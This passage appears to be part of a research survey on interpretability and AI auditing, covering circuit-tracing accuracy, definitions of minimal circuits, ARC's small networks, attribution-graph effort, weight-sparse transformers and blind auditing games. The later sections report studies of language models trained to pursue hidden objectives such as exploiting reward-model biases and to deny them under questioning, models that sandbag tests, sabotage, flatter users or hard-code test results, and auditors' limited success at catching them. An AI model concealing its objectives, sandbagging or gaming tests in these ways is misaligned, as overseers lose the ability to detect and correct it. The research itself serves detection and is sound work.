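An error is either a missing connection or a spurious one. Yin and colleagues also included a seventeenth case, in which the network must identify who receives something in a sentence. With that case added, attribution patching averaged 3.61 errors, EAP-ig 2.98 and CircuitLasso 3.16. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per case, against 33.7 for attribution patching and 49.1 for EAP-ig. A non-linear version made slightly fewer errors (2.84) but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Yin and colleagues claim that CircuitLasso is as accurate as the best patching-based method with a fraction of the computation, but they do not claim to have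 shown statistical equivalence.

The speed advantage looks real, but all the accuracy scores are poor. The 16 circuits have between two and eight connections, with an average of 3.3, so reporting no connections at all would score almost as well as attribution patching. No method recovered any of the circuits without an error. EAP-ig, the most accurate of the three methods in the table, found only one of the two connections in each of the nine smallest circuits. In one case all three methods missed every real connection and reported two false ones. If automated tracing misses at least half the connections in circuits this small, a tester has little reason to trust that a circuit from a large model is complete.

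For ordinary language models, nobody knows the correct circuit, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Aaron Mueller and colleagues, 2025) scores circuits from these models by how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behaviour. This is closer to fidelity than to faithfulness, because two different circuits can preserve the same behaviour equally well.

There may also be more than one circuit to find. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. For each type, he ranked every connection in Gemma-2-2B by importance, then compared the rankings. When he grouped types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, he got about five groups. One contained problems in which the first number is longer, and another contained those in which the second is longer.

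The number of groups depends on the cut-off, ranging from one group at 0.4 to a separate group for every type close to 1. But the division also showed up in the model's behaviour, since swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 per cent. A tester who traces how the model adds a two-digit number to an eight-digit one can't assume that the same circuit is used when the order is reversed.

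### Four meanings of "minimal"

A circuit that includes the whole network reproduces its output perfectly and explains nothing, so researchers look for small ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of a minimal circuit, using a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network combines six nodes by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise:

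| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 6 | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do nodes 4 and 5, and node 6 does nothing, so the output is always x₂. A circuit works if combining only its nodes also gives x₂ for every input.

| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal breaks the circuit | all six nodes |
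| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | node 1 |

The circuit of nodes 1, 2 and 3 is only locally minimal, because a tester can remove nodes 2 and 3 together but not either one alone. Nodes 2 and 4 also form a working circuit, because combining x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂ gives x₂. This circuit is subset-minimal because neither node works alone, but it has one more node than necessary, since node 1 is enough by itself.

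Hadad and colleagues use nodes 1 to 5 as their example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal but meets no stronger definition of minimality. This is a mistake by their own definitions. Removing any one of those five nodes changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a better example because node 6 can be removed without changing the output. It also shows how badly a search that removes one node at a time can do. In any order, the search removes only node 6 and stops at five nodes, although one would be enough.

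The stronger guarantees take more checks, where a check means finding out whether one candidate circuit works:

| Search | Guarantee | Checks for n components | Checks for 72 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | quasi-minimal | about log₂ n | 7 |
| One pass, trying to remove each component once | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 72 |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | locally minimal | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 2,628 |
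| Trying every subset | cardinally minimal | 2ⁿ | 4.7 × 10²¹ |

A single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit in only n checks if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. The XOR network lacks this property, since node 1 works alone but fails when node 2 is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if a check covers a whole range of inputs and, at the same time, a range of patched values at least as wide. Their proof also requires that every mixture of activity from different inputs could come from some single input. This condition is hard to meet, because the components of a trained network tend to vary together.

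Monotonicity also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit without trying every subset. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the full network, and every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are A alone, B with C, and C with D, the smallest circuit is A and C. Finding the smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it.

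Hadad and colleagues applied this to a digit classifier with 31 neurons, looking for blocking sets of up to three neurons. That takes at most 4,991 checks, compared with about two billion to check every subset. Because the search may miss larger blocking sets, the selection it returns may be too small to work, but no working circuit can be smaller. In some runs, the circuit from a single pass was the same size as this selection, which proves that it was the smallest possible.

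### Circuits with a guarantee

A circuit that matches the full network on a few images may stop matching when the pixels change slightly, so the same researchers wanted circuits that work on a continuous region of inputs. The region contained every image in which no pixel differed by more than a small fixed amount from one of three test images. The researchers attached a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both received the same image. They then used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network over whole ranges of inputs, to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance within the region.

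They ran the single-pass search in two ways. The sampled version removed a component if the circuit still matched the network on the three images themselves. The certified version removed it only if the verifier could prove a match throughout the region. The components were neurons in the digit classifier and image filters in the other networks:

| Network | Components | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: held across region | Certified: time | Certified: size |
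|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All the certified circuits held across the region, which was guaranteed because the search never removes a component without a proof. On TaxiNet, fewer than one in ten of the sampled circuits held, but certification took about 18,000 times as long as sampling. The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the sampled search had often removed just a few components too many.

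A circuit fails this test if even one input in the region pushes the difference over the tolerance, so a failure rate of 90 per cent does not mean that the circuits are wrong about 90 per cent of inputs. The sampled search was also a weak comparison, since it used only three images. A tester could add thousands of slightly altered images to the sample. Even if a thousand times as many images took a thousand times as long, the CIFAR-10 search would finish in about four minutes instead of 50. The resulting circuits would have no guarantee, but they might pass the test much more often, though Hadad and colleagues did not try this.

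The results also depend on the size of the region. On MNIST, 46 per cent of sampled circuits held when the permitted change to each pixel was half as large as in the table, and none held when it was five times as large. The certified circuits for that largest region contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, so they explained almost nothing. More circuits held under a weaker criterion. When a circuit only had to keep the network's chosen digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73 per cent of sampled circuits held, with about five neurons each. A figure such as 19.2 per cent is therefore meaningful only if the tester has decided which changes in the input matter and how closely the circuit must match the network.

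By a rough comparison, explaining the digit classifier takes more computing than training it only if the tester wants a proof. The classifier has 10,479 weights, and a network that small usually trains in a few minutes at most. The sampled search found a circuit for three images in less than a second, while the certified search, which provides a proof, took ten minutes.

The certified networks are tiny by current standards. On CIFAR-10, each of the 72 checks took about 41 seconds. At that rate, checking the 32,000 connections of GPT-2 Small one by one would take about 15 days, and it would actually take far longer because each check would involve a much larger network. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers now handle moderately large image networks but still have major difficulties with transformers.

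### Patched values and backup components

The certified circuits in the table hold for a range of inputs, but only when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the images fixed and let the activity outside the circuit take any value that inputs in the region could produce. On CIFAR-10, 46.4 per cent of the circuits found by patching with zeros still worked, as did 33.3 per cent of those found by patching with average activity. Across all four networks, the figures ranged from a third to just under two-thirds. Certified circuits always worked, but on CIFAR-10 they took about an hour and a half each to find and contained, on average, 65.6 of the network's 72 filters.

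Another problem is that a search that only looks for components with a large effect on the intact network can miss backups, which contribute little while the usual components are working. Kevin Wang and colleagues found such backups when they traced by hand how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name at the end of a sentence in which Mary gives John a bottle of milk. When they switched off the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads took over part of the job.

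Suppose a driving network has a component that triggers the brakes when an obstacle is close. A backup receives this component's signal and triggers the brakes only if the signal is absent. If the tester patches the whole first component, the backup takes over and the car still brakes, so the first component appears to do nothing. The backup also appears to do nothing, because patching it alone changes nothing while the first component is working.

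Patching single connections gives a better answer. If the tester changes only what the first component sends to the brakes, the backup still receives the normal signal and stays inactive. The car then fails to brake, which shows that the first component was responsible.

Attribution patching has more trouble with two components that are active at the same time. Suppose each sends a signal of 1 to the brakes, and any total of 1 or more has the same effect. A slight change to either signal makes no difference, so both gradients are zero and attribution patching discards both components. ACDC does better because it leaves the first connection patched while it tests the second. Patching the second would then change the braking, so ACDC keeps it and returns a circuit that works but contains only one of the two components.

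How much such an omission matters depends on what the tester wants to do. In the network with the backup, the first component correctly explains why the car braked on this occasion. But if an engineer disabled that component to stop the car from braking for plastic bags, the car would still brake for them.

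## Systems built and then decoded: direct comparisons of effort

Tracing a circuit takes human effort as well as computing time, because somebody has to work out what the circuit does. To compare that effort with the effort of design, researchers need a system that somebody has built and somebody has then tried to decode. A few such cases exist, but none of those below includes a record of the hours spent on both building and decoding.

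### Networks small enough to print on one page

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC trained them on four families of simple algorithmic tasks. It has spent by far the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. Given 5, 9 and 7, for example, the right answer is the third position.

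The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest that it studied in depth has 432, and there it failed. For each network it studied, ARC also designed one by hand to do the same task:

| Weights | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of hand-built network | ARC's understanding of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
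| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | partial |

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. In the hand-built network for this case, one neuron ends up holding the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by 0. For 5 and then 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2. The network scores the first position 0 − 2 = −2 and the second position 2 − 0 = 2, so it correctly picks the second.

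The trained network does nearly the same thing. If the two numbers are x₀ and x₁, the difference between its scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. ARC showed that in four of the regions, any inequality between the coefficients favours the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients must be equal for the network to always be right, but they agree only to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

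In ARC's view, an analyst who understands why a network performs well should be able to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running it on examples. ARC's practical standard is that the estimate should be at least as close as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For the smallest network, the calculation used a handful of operations to get an estimate about as close as one from tens of thousands of samples.

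ARC's stricter standard is a count of coincidences, in which each fact the analyst checks that could as easily have gone the other way adds one bit of surprise. The explanation of the smallest network contains 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of its weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 22 for their near-equality in the other two. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, and thinks 40 plausibly qualifies. An analyst can't meet this standard in a deep network by checking every region, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

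The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons. ARC worked out that five of them roughly track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one of the recent numbers. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections for this approach. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences estimates its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching that estimate by reasoning from the weights would be a major research breakthrough.

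Several readers tried anyway and posted their progress in replies. One found a simple formula that closely approximates the activity of four neurons from the largest number so far, the second largest so far and how long ago the largest arrived, but conceded that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Another found that the neurons' joint activity follows a spiral as the sequence goes on, so its angle indicates a position. When someone asked whether this could become an estimate of accuracy, that reader replied with a method for calculating the network's final state, given which neurons are active at each step.

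This is progress, but it does not meet ARC's test because the replies contain no estimate of the network's accuracy. The second reader had made the network easier to study by setting every number except the two largest to zero, which also raised its accuracy to 100 per cent. So the errors must come from the other eight numbers, and an account that leaves those out can't be used to predict how often the network goes wrong.

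The hand-built networks offer a more direct comparison between design and discovery. ARC could design a network that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 99 per cent accuracy, but could not fully explain a less accurate one produced by training. The designers had an advantage, though, because their network has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. They also got the idea for it from the five neurons they had decoded, so the design relied on partial discovery.

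A tester who only wants to know such a network's accuracy can run the 10,000 samples. ARC's test matters more for failures too rare to appear in a sample, and estimating low probabilities is one of the uses ARC intends.

### One network with thousands of explanations

Even a tester who finds an explanation that fits may not have found the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

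The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, by choosing an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Exclusive or can be computed by checking that at least one input is on but not both, or by checking whether only the first is on or only the second is. An algorithm passed if the researchers could match its intermediate results to groups of neurons, so that overwriting those neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms on this network, and both passed, with a total of 159 different matches.

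Suppose this network compares two obstacle sensors and raises a fault warning when exactly one detects something. The left sensor is known to give false alarms, so an engineer wants to silence the warning when only that sensor has fired. If a tester reports that the network checks for "only left" and "only right" separately, the engineer knows to disable the "only left" check. The other algorithm has no such check, so reporting it wouldn't tell the engineer what to disable.

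White-box access is not enough to determine which report is right. Testers could tell apart the two imaginary networks for the gap controller by looking inside them, but Méloux and colleagues had already looked at everything in theirs. The engineer can, however, ask how each tester checked the report. If the tester overwrote the neurons for "only left" in the complete network and the warning changed as predicted, the repair has a good chance of working, whatever other explanations exist. A circuit that gives the right outputs when run alone does not provide this assurance, because the engineer has to make the repair with the rest of the network in place.

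Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar practical position, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. That may satisfy an engineer, but it is less satisfactory for an accident investigator who has to state why the warning failed to sound and has two incompatible accounts.

The number of explanations rose quickly with network size. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. A complete search was impossible for larger networks, so the researchers searched only the last few layers of one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits.

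These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem. A circuit with one useless connection added counts as a separate circuit, and most of the networks computed a single trivial function with more neurons than they needed. When the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer clear beyond four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation would also rule out many candidates, but in these experiments more than one remained.

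### A microprocessor whose design is known

When people have designed a chip, an analysis of how it works can be checked against the known design. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an early Atari games console. A small team had designed it over a few years. Another team had since photographed the silicon, recovered the connections among all 3,510 transistors and written a simulator. Jonas and Kording could therefore record and alter every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

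"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running three video games. In 1,565 cases the removal made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, but an analyst who saw only the removal results might conclude that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor. Activation patching in a language model carries the same risk, since a component that matters only for one set of prompts may have a much more general function.

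Other methods also produced apparent findings. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as six patterns did identify the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the processor works by fetching an instruction, decoding it and sending data to the parts that carry it out. Jonas and Kording concluded that they had fallen well short of a satisfying understanding, despite having all the data they could want.

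Jonas and Kording's study is good evidence that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it, but it is only weak evidence about effort. They don't report how many hours the work took, and they deliberately used the methods naively to see what would come out. They also recorded the processor only while three games were starting up. A test engineer with the same simulator could run a program that only adds numbers and see which transistors it needs. Jonas and Kording say that isolating a single function in this way could have made their removal experiment more meaningful.

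Electrical engineering students learn how processors work, but they start from the modules the designers named, and the recovered wiring does not include those names.

### Hours per circuit

Published figures for human effort come mostly from work on attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features were active while a language model processed one prompt, and how strongly each influenced the others and the output. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that understanding the circuits in these graphs took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

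The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" per prompt means three, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours.

Much of the work is grouping features that represent the same concept, such as all the features related to Texas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts a full annotation at one to two researcher-hours, and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) puts it at about two hours for an experienced person. Both papers cite earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues instead of reporting new measurements, so the three estimates, though they agree, are not independent.

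Language models can now do this sorting. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five passages that strongly activate it, then group the descriptions. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 features and 61 cents for one of about 585. They tested the method on 100 questions that require an intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. The method found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 cases. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely.

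The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, at a cost of about 5 cents each, or around $50 in total. Annotating them by hand, at one to two hours each, would take a person six months to a year of full-time work. A second language model rated the graphs for interest, and the researchers looked at ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model under study was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active even though the sentence did not mention water, and the model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

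In the test on capitals, though, Patel and colleagues already knew which intermediate step to look for, because researchers had found it by hand in earlier work. When they tried arithmetic, where some of the structure is also known, the labels were too coarse to show it. Their method ignores each feature's position in the network and its influence on other features, both of which a human analyst would use.

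Birardi and Paulo's program runs each feature on several related prompts and assigns it to a group by fixed rules. To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". It did for 40 of the 49 other states when the program chose the Texas groups, for 38 when a person chose them, and for none when the features were random. The program chose the groups for the other 49 states in both cases, so the comparison with a person covers only the Texas groups.

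The result also depends on the subject. Similar swaps succeeded for 78 per cent of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, but only 19 per cent of pairs of paintings and their painters. Both figures count a pair as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked, including after a search for the right strength when the first attempt failed. Labelling now takes little effort because it is automated, but Birardi and Paulo's figures suggest that an analyst still needs to check whether the labels still apply to each new subject.

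### Making the system readable in the first place

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should avoid the need for decoding by making high-stakes decisions with models that people can read, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that sometimes disagrees with the original model will sometimes mislead people about the decision, while one that always agreed would make the original unnecessary. Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. She argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

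However, Rudin accepts that readable models can take considerable computation and expert knowledge to build, so some of the effort moves from the tester to the designer.

Language is a harder case, because a single word in a prompt gives little information about what the model should write next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make small language models easier to understand. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

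The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks to a set standard. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall. One task was to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the point where the text ends.

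Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens the model has read so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15 (the numbers here are invented). A nested list has two open brackets, so after 10 tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. After 20 tokens the average drops to 0.1, and the model closes only one.

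Gao and colleagues predicted this failure on long lists from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also got the model to wrongly close two brackets on a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. The result is useful to a tester because the 20 tasks alone would not have given anyone a reason to try a very long list.

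Even in these models, the researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple. That is longer than the few hours Anthropic reported for an attribution graph, but the researchers were trying to explain individual neurons and weights, and they checked their descriptions by patching. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, suggests that some of this work could get easier. It reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models.

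Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, which are built to be easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of remaining weights fixed improves both, but the researchers have not got past tens of millions of remaining weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way.

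One objection to Rudin, and to this work, is that readable design does not help a tester whose employer already owns an unreadable system. The owner can sometimes replace that system with a readable one, as Bastani and colleagues did with their Pong network, but no readable replacement of comparable ability is available for a large language model.

Gao and colleagues' preliminary answer is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of each into that of the other. In a test on an ordinary four-layer model, they found the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, switched it from double to single, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon,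 had a weaker effect.

Because training a sparse copy of everything a large model does would cost too much, they suggest copying only its behaviour on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. The tester would then be reading a surrogate again. The bridges tie this surrogate to the original's internal activity as well as its outputs, whereas a decision tree is tied only to the outputs. But two successful edits in a four-layer model are not enough to show that the surrogate and the original decide in the same way.

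## Blind audits of language models with a planted objective

Jonas and Kording knew what their processor was for, and ARC chose the tasks its networks learned, but someone auditing a language model may not know whether there is anything to find. Researchers recreate this situation in an auditing game. One team trains a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and other teams, who don't know the objective, try to discover it within a fixed time. The first team can score the others because it knows the answer.

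*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the blind auditing game on which most later work builds. Four teams with black-box or white-box access to a model tried to discover its planted objective, and three succeeded.

### Planting the objective and hiding it

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a separate network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases that a language model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of exploiting these biases. It produced answers that reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes that include chocolate, whether or not those answers served the user.

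Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, counted the biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model came to exploit those more often too, which suggests it had learned a general objective instead of a list of habits. Finally, they had another language model interrogate it and trained it to prefer answers that revealed nothing.

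An auditor wins by stating the objective, which takes a sentence or two. The game therefore tests whether auditors can discover what connects a model's odd habits, and doesn't require them to find the circuit that produces those habits.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model. This worked well on the replicated model before the concealment stage. When a user asked why it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it attributed the habit to biases in reward models. After the concealment stage, it described the odds format as just a helpful way to express probabilities. In 100 automated interrogations, the disclosure rate fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew the secret.

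Because a language model can continue any text, an auditor can also question it indirectly, by having it write the user's next message or complete a third-person account of an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2 per cent of the user messages and 11.4 per cent of the third-person accounts revealed something about the biases. At those rates, an auditor would have about a 91 per cent chance of getting at least one leak from 20 third-person accounts, but would need about 250 user messages for a 95 per cent chance. Generating that many samples takes little effort, but the auditor has to recognise the leak. However, both methods essentially failed on the replicated model.

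Asking the model whether it has a hidden objective is worth trying first because it takes little time, but a denial is weak evidence when someone may have trained the model to deny having one.

### Auditing agents

A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) introduced agents, built from language models, that carry out audits and can start afresh as often as the researchers like. The investigator agent could chat with the model under audit, examine its internal features and search its training data by meaning. It solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of runs.

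The investigator tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Four independent runs would include at least one right answer about 43 per cent of the time, so pooling many runs should have done better, unless the runs tended to fail together or the pooling discarded some correct findings.

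Anthropic built two other agents for narrower tasks. One turns a description of a behaviour into a test for it, and in 88 per cent of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many transcripts it produces.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the auditing game into a benchmark with 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that describe it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model to conceal it. This produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in total.

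In each audit, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 audits of each model for each set, which makes about 11,600 audits in all. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful audits |
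|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper has the model continue many raw texts | black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper has the model write many user messages | black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper supplies the opening words of many answers | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | black-box | 30.9% |
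| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes varied prompts and returns all the responses together. It matters because the agents used the same methods poorly without it. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it.

The scoring is generous because an agent that makes one correct guess isn't penalised for nine wrong ones. In practice, somebody would have to investigate all ten. Finding an easily noticed behaviour, such as constant flattery, also counts as much as finding a secret loyalty.

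### Whether white-box tools help

White-box tools raised the average success rate for only one of the four types of model. The rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It changed by less than a point on models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, white-box tools did worse than ordinary chat, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. The conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training were the hardest to audit, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

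One of the behaviours was scepticism towards laws regulating AI. On a document-trained version with the weaker concealment, ordinary chat revealed it in one of 16 audits. Sparse autoencoder features raised this to eight. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, raised it to 14, but two of the black-box methods with a helper reached 15.

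Useful clues did not always lead the agents to the answer. One model hard-coded the expected test results and presented the code as a complete solution. The autoencoder correctly showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Other tools produced misleading clues. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating these faults.

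These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's 2025 finding that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning the Marks game. One reason may be that none of the AuditBench tools searches the training data. Another may be that Marks and colleagues used an autoencoder trained partly on the invented documents, which probably made it better at representing what those documents described. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know which documents to include.

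Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard autoencoder on their replicated model instead. They still found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They did not run a blind game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

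If an objective comes from documents, searching those documents is probably the most direct way to find it. But an outside tester seldom has them, and an objective that emerged from reinforcement learning might not appear in any document.

### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They gave auditors five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

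After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In a further phase of up to 80 hours, they were also allowed to train the models, and their final classifications were correct for two of the five. The two phases took up to 48 hours per model, and the result was worse than the average from tossing a coin, although five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate.

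Auditors did much better against models that had not been trained in concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person and an auditing agent examined five models, three of which tried to sabotage Anthropic. They identified all three and did not accuse the other two. The contrast suggests that much of the difficulty comes from concealment, but the two games also involved different behaviours and methods.

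When hidden objectives are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose one model in 50 has a hidden objective, and an audit catches 90 per cent of those models but also flags 10 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 18 correctly and 98 wrongly.

### Whether stated reasoning gives the real causes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes almost no extra effort, but the reasons written there may not be what produced the answer.

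A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answers by changing that possible cause. Suppose a model picks option B on 20 of 100 questions. The tester adds a note to each question claiming that an expert favours B, and the model now picks B on 70. The note must have changed at least 50 answers. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only ten of the 70 cases, at least 40 explanations leave out the note even though it changed the answer.

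*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same principle to explanations in general. A good explanation should help someone predict how the model's answer would change if the input were different. The paper therefore scores an interpretability tool by how much better a predictor does at this with the tool than without it. This is a stricter test than fidelity on recorded inputs because it includes changes chosen to separate one cause from another.

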